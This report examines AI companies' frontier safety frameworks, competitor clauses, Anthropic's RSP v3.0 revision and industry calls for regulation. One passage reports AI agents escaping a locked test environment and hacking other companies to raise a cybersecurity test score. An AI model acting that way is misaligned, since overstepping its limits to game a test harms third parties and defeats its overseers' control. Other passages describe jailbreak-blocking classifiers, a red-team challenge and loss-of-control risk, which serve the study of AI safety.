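Anthropic also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve a risk report if the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In an appendix, it promises to be more cautious in some situations. For example, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model has catastrophic risk under control, it will match their level of safety and delay its own models if necessary.

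Companies don't always loosen their frameworks when they revise them, and Meta's revision made its test harder to escape. Under the old test, which considered only what a model uniquely enabled, Meta could have pointed to comparable models elsewhere. The revised test is whether a model would materially contribute to a catastrophic scenario. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta couldn't rule that out if the model were released without safeguards, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk" and relied on refusals and other safeguards to reduce the risk.

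Meta now also asks whether an outcome would be possible without any general-purpose AI, a baseline that no rival can change. Similarly, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, OpenAI measures help with known biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. That document, which is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, has no competitor clause.

Google defines its misuse thresholds against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, so rivals' actions don't affect whether a model counts as dangerous. But once a model passes a threshold, the company may consider rivals' safeguards when deciding whether its own are sufficient, so the level of protection it requires can fall if theirs does.

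### Whether a company has used a clause

Williams and colleagues describe no case of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its formal clause, so outsiders should be able to tell if that happens. The lack of an announcement from Google proves little, because the company considers rivals' safeguards as one factor among several in an internal assessment, and the public might never learn if a rival's carelessness had led it to approve a release. A GovAI team member complained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

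In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The paper didn't mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and said that the model required stronger safeguards.

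This is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI would invoke the clause as soon as safeguards became burdensome. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI was also responding to a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The clause may also have been unavailable, since OpenAI could use it only if a rival had a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards.

### Three judgements a company has to get right

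To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how relaxing its own safeguards would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how the company would make these judgements.

Companies have trouble establishing whether even their own models have passed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before it had established whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. It knows far less about a competitor's model, and may have to rely on a model card or press release, which may report different tests or exaggerate the results. Testing each other's models would help, but companies do this only sometimes.

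A company unsure about its own model can assume the worst and add safeguards, as Anthropic did. But if it assumes the worst about a rival's model, it takes a first step toward removing its own safeguards. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is a sensible way to address this risk, provided the company follows it.

Rivals' safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons. One company might remove dangerous biology from its training data and another might filter requests. The results could be much the same, but an outsider who only chats with the models could easily miss the first method. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they can hardly show that a rival's are worse.

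The company has to be right on all three points. If it has an 80% chance of being right on each and the errors are independent, it will be right on all three only 51% of the time. In practice its errors probably all favor release, since a company that wants to release a product has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate everyone else's.

### When risks add up and when they don't

The third judgement, about total risk, depends on the kind of harm. Suppose six companies offer equally capable models. Five have good safeguards and leave 1 unit of risk each, while the sixth is careless and leaves 10. The five then relax their safeguards until each leaves 9 units. Each is still more protective than the sixth, as OpenAI's clause requires.

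| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks add up | 5 × 1 + 10 = 15 | 5 × 9 + 10 = 55 |
| Attackers all use the laxest model | 10 | 10 |

Accidents belong in the first row because people who get bad medical advice from a chatbot, or whose delusions it encourages, didn't choose that chatbot for its weak safeguards. They were using it anyway, so every company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own customers to these harms.

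Loss of control belongs in the same category. If each poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues think the combined risk could be worse than the sum of the individual risks, because escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour.

Deliberate misuse is the risk most likely to fit the second row. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so safeguards on five models achieve little if a sixth answers every question. But when a company relaxes its safeguards to match a rival, total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know which model is laxest, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by combining it with others. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third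 unlikely, since attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths than by using one alone.

When the five companies relax their safeguards, the risk rises even if only a few attackers don't switch to the laxest model. Suppose 70% of attackers find that model and the other 30% use the one they already have, split equally among the six. Before the five companies relax, the average model leaves 2.5 units, so the risk per attacker is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 7.75. Afterwards, the average model leaves about 9.2 units and the risk per attacker rises by about a quarter, to 9.75.

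Theft of model weights resembles misuse, because a thief can target the company with the weakest security. Google gives this reason for adjusting its security levels to those of similar models. For models that can fully automate AI research, Google recommends much stronger security, but stresses that the whole field has to adopt it.

Google's framework roughly follows the distinction between the two rows. It lists rivals' safeguards among the factors to consider for misuse, but not among those for AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The lists are only examples, so Google hasn't ruled out considering rivals' safeguards in the second case too. OpenAI's clause treats weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself the same way, so OpenAI would have to make the distinction when it judged whether relaxing its safeguards would "meaningfully increase" overall risk.

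That test gets easier to pass as more companies relax. In the example, the first company to go from 1 unit to 9 raises the total from 15 to 23, an increase of 53%. The fifth adds the same 8 units but raises the total from 47 to 55, an increase of only 17%. Smaller steps are even harder to notice. A company that goes from 1 unit to 1.5 adds about 3% to the original total and could reasonably call that negligible, but if all five do it, the total rises by 17%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

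In the same example, a national law seems to help most with accidents. Suppose a law holds the five careful companies at 1 unit each, and the sixth is abroad and out of reach. The law keeps accident risk at 15 instead of 55, but it does nothing about attackers who can use the foreign model.

### The case for the clauses and the case against

Defenders of these clauses argue mainly that safeguards nobody else adopts may protect very little. Safeguards take time and money to build and sometimes block legitimate requests. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the company might do more good by spending the money on something else. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable but argue mainly that its conditions seldom hold.

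Defenders can also argue that a written exception is more honest than a promise the company would secretly break under pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes a similar point about the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, saying that honesty about constraints is on balance preferable to commitments a company won't follow in practice. The argument works well for OpenAI's clause, which names a trigger and requires an announcement. It was much weaker for Google's February 2025 sentence, because readers couldn't tell from it when the promise would stop applying.

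The clauses might also deter rivals from cutting their safeguards, though the companies don't make this argument in their frameworks. A competitor clause could make public the threat of retaliation that keeps both companies careful in a repeated game. But the threat deters only a rival that would be worse off if other companies relaxed their safeguards, and the most careless company may not mind if they do.

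The main criticism of these clauses is that they let the least careful company set the standard. If one company abandons its safeguards, the clauses could allow several others to lower theirs at once. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival prevents a spiral below the rival's level, but still allows OpenAI to drop almost to that level.

Even a company that has broken no promise can lead rivals to relax their safeguards. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below the critical threshold. Williams and colleagues point out that this could lead Meta to accept weaker safeguards, and companies that compare themselves with Meta might then lower theirs.

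Existing law may already discourage companies from using these clauses. A company that introduces a safeguard has shown that it recognises the risk. If it later removes the safeguard because of a competitor, it can hardly tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. The brief doesn't include a full legal analysis, and nobody knows how a court would treat an AI company in that position.

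### What a clause reveals about competition

A company that writes a competitor clause has considered that its rivals might be less careful. To show that it gave in to pressure from those rivals, critics would need to identify a safeguard it weakened and provide evidence that it did so because of a rival's actions.

Companies' motives for writing these clauses must partly be inferred. The companies that justified their clauses said their safeguards would achieve little if others didn't have them. As of October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, none of the frameworks explicitly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason. OpenAI came closest by saying it would stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". But a company would have little reason to drop a safeguard that didn't burden it, so fear of losing business probably played some part.

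The publication dates are weak evidence that the companies were responding to a tougher market. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their wording in February 2025, but that was also the deadline for the Seoul frameworks, so they would have been writing these documents then anyway. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks and had no earlier text to loosen. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI added or widened a clause in an existing framework. Advocates of binding law can fairly count those three changes as loosened promises, though Google has since withdrawn the broadest part of its wording.

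Advocates can also quote the companies' own reasoning. Google still writes that some of its safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In its 2024 clause, Anthropic promised to ask the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause. These statements support a rule that applies to everyone, but they don't show that competition has already made a model less safe.

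The Seoul promise not to release a model whose risk is too high has no exception for cases where a rival is careless. A company that used its framework's clause about rivals to release such a model would have to rely on the Seoul commitments' statement that its approach may evolve.

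## What company insiders say about why commitments were loosened

With version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. This differs from adding a competitor clause, which leaves a strict promise in the text but gives the company a way around it. Anthropic announced its reasons the same day, its chief science officer discussed them with TIME, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long defence. Outsiders seldom hear this much from insiders about why a company loosened a promise, and these insiders don't entirely agree.

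### What version 3.0 changed

The old policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each tied to a capability threshold. ASL-3, for example, includes stronger protection of model weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. If a model was going to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause development and release. Anthropic (2026) says it deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined in 2023 because it couldn't yet tell what much more capable models would need.

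The table shows the main differences, based on the comparison by GovAI.

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Anthropic pauses | No promise to pause |
| Security that could stop hostile states from stealing weights | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Specified for two levels beyond current capabilities | Specified for the next level only |
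| A model that could replace a junior AI researcher | Anthropic has to argue in detail that it has made the risk acceptable | No such threshold |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In place | Still in place, and promised whatever rivals do |

Anthropic loosened its promise about future safeguards but didn't remove any it was already using. Its old policy set a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless. The new policy starts from a lower standard, which Anthropic raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept several internal controls, including an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its main procedures.

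Anthropic also added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and how well the safeguards work, and estimates the overall risk. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they pose significant extra risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress toward them.

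Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is both capable enough to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields, and the subject of a report that Anthropic judges it has redacted significantly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky admits that the bar should ideally be somewhat lower. He explains that an unreasonable reviewer could do the company a lot of damage, since Anthropic can't easily argue in public about confidential details. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the safety nonprofits that might do the work, and could become major donors to them.

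### How the new documents have worked so far

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, to the redaction rules, and to how the company governs and reviews the reports.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic admitted in its August report to running 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months when its bioweapon filters were off, and that it downgraded its own verdict from February. Anthropic would probably have left out such embarrassing details if it wanted the reports only for publicity.

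Outside review has also gone ahead, although Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redactions.

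One of the Roadmap's goals was for Anthropic to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet, and Anthropic had said in advance that it was moderately confident of meeting this one.

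None of this replaces a pause. GovAI points out that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal under the old policy, but a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk and defends the release probably won't. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm.

### Which of the reasons are about competition

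Anthropic and its staff gave five main reasons for the change. We can see which depend on competition by supposing that Anthropic's closest rival had been two years behind.

| Reason | With no close rival |
|---|---|
| Competitors are racing ahead | The reason disappears |
| Tests can't show clearly whether a model has passed a threshold | It mostly remains, but slow studies would have time to finish |
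| Governments have acted slowly | It matters less, because there is less need for rules that bind others |
| No single company can build some of the safeguards | It remains, but Anthropic could afford to wait for help |
| A threshold that triggers a pause tempts the company to deny reaching it | The temptation is weaker, because a pause costs less |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the bluntest about rivals, telling TIME in remarks quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also argued that Anthropic would probably lose its relevance if it stopped, and that it added no risk by continuing while others did the same. This last claim is the marginal-risk argument again, which is much weaker for accidents and loss of control than for deliberate misuse.

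Anthropic argues similarly in its new policy. GovAI identifies the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic writes that if it fell behind, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". As of October 2025, no company's framework had openly given competitive disadvantage as a reason for relaxing safeguards. Anthropic's did four months later, although the company presented the disadvantage as a loss to the public rather than to its shareholders.

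Anthropic illustrates the trouble with its tests using the example of biological weapons risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The science would be immature in any market, but rapid competition makes it harder for slow experiments to keep up with new models.

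The uncertainty also undermined the political purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching one would persuade governments and other companies to act. Karnofsky expects a long period in which nobody can prove either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, and he thinks a company that paused alone during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Anthropic said that government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, admitted that "we misjudged what the environment would look like". Karnofsky gives this less weight, saying that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by February 2026 and didn't prompt the revision.

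Security is the clearest example of a safeguard that Anthropic can't build alone. The company cites a report in which RAND, a US research organisation, says the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have strong enough protection ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

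### What Karnofsky means by design flaws

Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about "learning from design flaws". Some of the flaws he describes have little to do with rivals. For example, to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few ambitious measures, such as limits on how much data can leave its systems. He supports that work but worries it drew effort from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. He found the ASL-4 goals so daunting and abstract that they were no longer useful targets for staff.

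On the pause commitment, however, Karnofsky concedes that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. The commitment's flaw, then, was largely that it bound only Anthropic. That is an argument about competition, even though he rejects the idea that the race is a coordination problem. His account is closer to Kaplan's than it looks, at least on this part of the policy.

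If Anthropic declared, after its own tests, that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the policy would require a pause that he thought would be extremely damaging to the company and do little visible good. He admits that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

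This admission deserves more weight than the complaints about rivals because it reflects badly on the speaker's own employer. A law that required a company to stop when its own test results crossed a threshold would create the same temptation, and heavy fines would make it stronger. Someone outside the company would therefore need to run the tests, or at least check them.

The timing makes it unlikely that a particular rival's release prompted the change. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before Anthropic published it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, recalled discussions of a similar plan in January 2025. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was arguably in the lead by the time version 3.0 came out. If competition caused the change, it did so through constant market pressure rather than a sudden shock.

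The insiders all have an interest in the matter. An executive whose company has just dropped a burdensome promise looks better if rivals forced the decision or if the promise was badly designed. Karnofsky joined Anthropic after it had made the promise, but he had helped METR develop the idea behind it, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He acknowledges that people inside the company give different accounts of what changed, and he believes both his own and the official one are honest. That seems possible, since people can want the same result for different reasons.

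### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people outside the company had understood the pause commitment as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus with the Sirens. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the weights from state-backed hackers. He thinks version 3.0 broke a meaningful promise.

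Habryka's best documentary evidence is an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Someone had complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger called this an "exceedingly lazy" take and said the conditions were very clear and printed in bold. After Anthropic revised the policy, he maintained that he had only been describing its conditions, not promising that they would never change. This is a possible reading of his words, but probably not how most readers took them at the time.

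Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, and that it had always warned in the text that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The first point is correct, but the second fits the competitor clause of October 2024 much better than the original policy's emergency exception. Even the 2024 clause applied only if a careless rival was at or near a threshold, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold first, as thezvi notes.

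Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He and METR wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards sooner, give legislators something to copy and create more agreement about the risks. METR's original description of such policies suggested an escape clause for cases where incautious developers rushed ahead. But Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression that the promise was binding, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

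Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, said Anthropic and its staff had used the apparent firmness of the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Thomas conceded that the company's early text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those at fault. He also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment.

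Thomas disagreed about regulation, saying the company had meant to make laws more likely by showing that such commitments worked in practice. This dispute matters to the case for binding law because a promise that delays legislation and is then loosened does more harm than no promise. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the EU now require companies to publish frameworks, which supports Thomas's account. But Karnofsky doubts that legislators have come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause, the parts of the policy that Anthropic loosened.

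By the definitions used for the other cases, Anthropic loosened this promise. It rewrote the promise in public, gave reasons, and said it had not yet reached the point where the old policy would have required a pause. Habryka objects that calling something a commitment is misleading if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky answers that a revision that took a year of effort hardly counts as changing it "anytime". Both have a point, but a year of internal debate does little to protect people outside the company who had no part in it.

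The critics mostly didn't want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thought the old RSP was unworkable and that the company should never have published it. He says he had warned employees for years that nobody could achieve the level of security it required, and that Anthropic would have to change the standard or destroy itself as a business. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he thought that stopping because of the RSP would look like self-sabotage. On his account, the company carelessly drafted a promise it should have known it couldn't keep, and competition then made it harder to keep.

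Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, made a broader claim. He couldn't recall an AI company that had kept a promise to do something expensive for safety once "the bill comes due". He allowed one partial exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with a promise of an ethics board. Yudkowsky is a committed pessimist and was relying on memory, not a systematic survey. Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 is a possible counterexample, although the company later described their cost as reasonable.

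### GovAI's mixed verdict

GovAI's reviewers were rather negative at first and became more positive as they studied the new policy. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last option, and thought the Risk Reports and Roadmap partly made up for the loss of the commitment.

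They still had considerable doubts. They thought Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their own promises without adding any transparency in return. They also thought Anthropic could have made further promises on its own without much burden, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

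GovAI also argued that if, by Anthropic's own reasoning, no company can realistically be careful alone and only regulation can fix that, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for regulation. GovAI acknowledged that Anthropic was doing some of this in a difficult political climate, but judged that it was not doing enough.

### From explaining the retreat to asking for a law

Anthropic's campaign became much more visible over the following months. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, together with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. In the essay, he compared politicians to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. By mid-July, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published plans too. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on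 AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role.

The subject became more urgent on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that society might need time to adapt to some of the new capabilities.

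A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers, and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

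The letter was more cautious than its reputation suggests. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not to slow it immediately. IFP, a Washington think tank, reads the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. None of these claims is about broken promises. The letter shows that many insiders doubt their companies can manage this risk alone, but it isn't testimony that rivalry made anyone loosen a safeguard.

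*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a company statement in which OpenAI supported the letter's aim. The statement said that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, which a company can say without committing to anything.

Amodei asked for something more immediate on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies had to slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. His plan had three steps:

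1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that someone independent can verify what they do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

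Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, while the other two depend on other people. This closely resembles the division in version 3.0, where Anthropic makes modest promises alone and recommends the more demanding ones to everyone. It also fits the prediction that competition weakens the most burdensome promises first.

Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement among the major companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Policymakers were less united, and *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) described them as stuck on how to balance safety and innovation. The first official response to the plea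 for common rules was another voluntary, unenforced accord, which the companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. VandeHei and Allen report that the outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Amodei wrote that the only way to ensure that everyone complies is to "mandate it in law".

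He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also hasn't given up on voluntary action. He thinks careful companies can start a "race to the top" by attracting staff and customers their rivals also want. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition can strengthen some promises as well as weaken others. Practices are presumably most likely to spread this way if recruits can see them and rivals can afford them.

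Other leaders spoke out at about the same time. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and for companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". These leaders disagree about the details, but they all now reject letting each company set its own limits.

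### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would obtain rules that suit them and hurt smaller competitors. He argued that such requirements impose fixed costs. If audits and embedded evaluators cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $200 million would spend 25%.

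The objection's strength depends on which companies the law covers. Sacks was particularly concerned about the many small, customised models that businesses use, and a law limited to the few frontier companies would not cover most of those. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. Extending the law to smaller models would make Sacks's point about cost much stronger, while exempting them would leave part of the danger in place.

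He had made a broader accusation in September, when he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had drawn new attention to AI reform, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. That claim would need its own evidence, and the argument about fixed costs doesn't depend on it.

Two other critics distrusted the source of the proposals. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that the big companies did not need to capture the rules because they were writing them themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had posted two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing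 to go public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic.

Anthropic's lead makes its motives hard to judge. Limiting how fast every company can move could preserve the leader's advantage, which gives cynics good reason to distrust the offer. But Karnofsky had argued in February that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, because nobody can accuse it of trying to escape defeat. The same proposal from a company in fifth place would look like a plea for the others to wait.

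Self-interested proposals can still be right. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rule that binds every company leaves each of them better off, so self-interested companies should want one. It is harder to tell whether the particular rules they suggest would protect the public or only the companies themselves. A legislature can reduce the risk of self-serving rules by taking the industry's diagnosis seriously but getting the details from somebody else. Sacks's testimony also deserves less weight, because he advises a president whose administration had just settled for a voluntary accord.

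Actions that cost the companies money are better evidence of their sincerity than what they ask for. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by the end of November Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up. VandeHei and Allen add that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. They also cite reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, so pressure from staff may have contributed.

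Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back models while it still faced competition. Kaplan had said in February that stopping training wouldn't help anyone. The six-week delay was far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared, so the two positions are compatible, but the company evidently had some room to be careful despite the competition. In April, thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Six weeks is probably too short to settle the matter.

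## Promises that were kept

In May 2025 Anthropic kept a burdensome safety promise by releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger filters and security that its policy required for more dangerous models. It did so without knowing whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. This is one of the cases that count against the advocates' first claim, that voluntary promises fail.

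### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy required these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the decision a precaution, but the policy also covered uncertain cases. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to add the safeguards unless it had established that a model was well below the threshold. It could have avoided this only by finishing the tests with a reassuring result or by holding back the model.

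The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block answers that would help with a weapon. Anthropic wrote rules for which uses are prohibited, which are acceptable but close to dangerous ones, and which are harmless. It then generated examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on almost any question in a field, because it thought an amateur would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.

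Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to break an earlier version of the safeguards. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work. The released version used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false alarms, so it may have been easier to beat. Anthropic also offered up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and let vetted customers with a legitimate need use the model without the classifiers.

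Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, the limit slows theft enough to give the security team time to notice. For example, a thief limited to 1 megabyte per second would need more than 11 days to copy 1 terabyte (both figures are invented).

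Anthropic had to meet the security standard by the activation, and it loosened the standard eight days before. It changed a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. So Anthropic kept a security promise that it had just loosened, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused it of retreating at the time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky admits that people disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it had to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard without the limits on outgoing data.

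The filters had a gap too, since Anthropic had left them off for contractors, as it later admitted.

### What the safeguards cost

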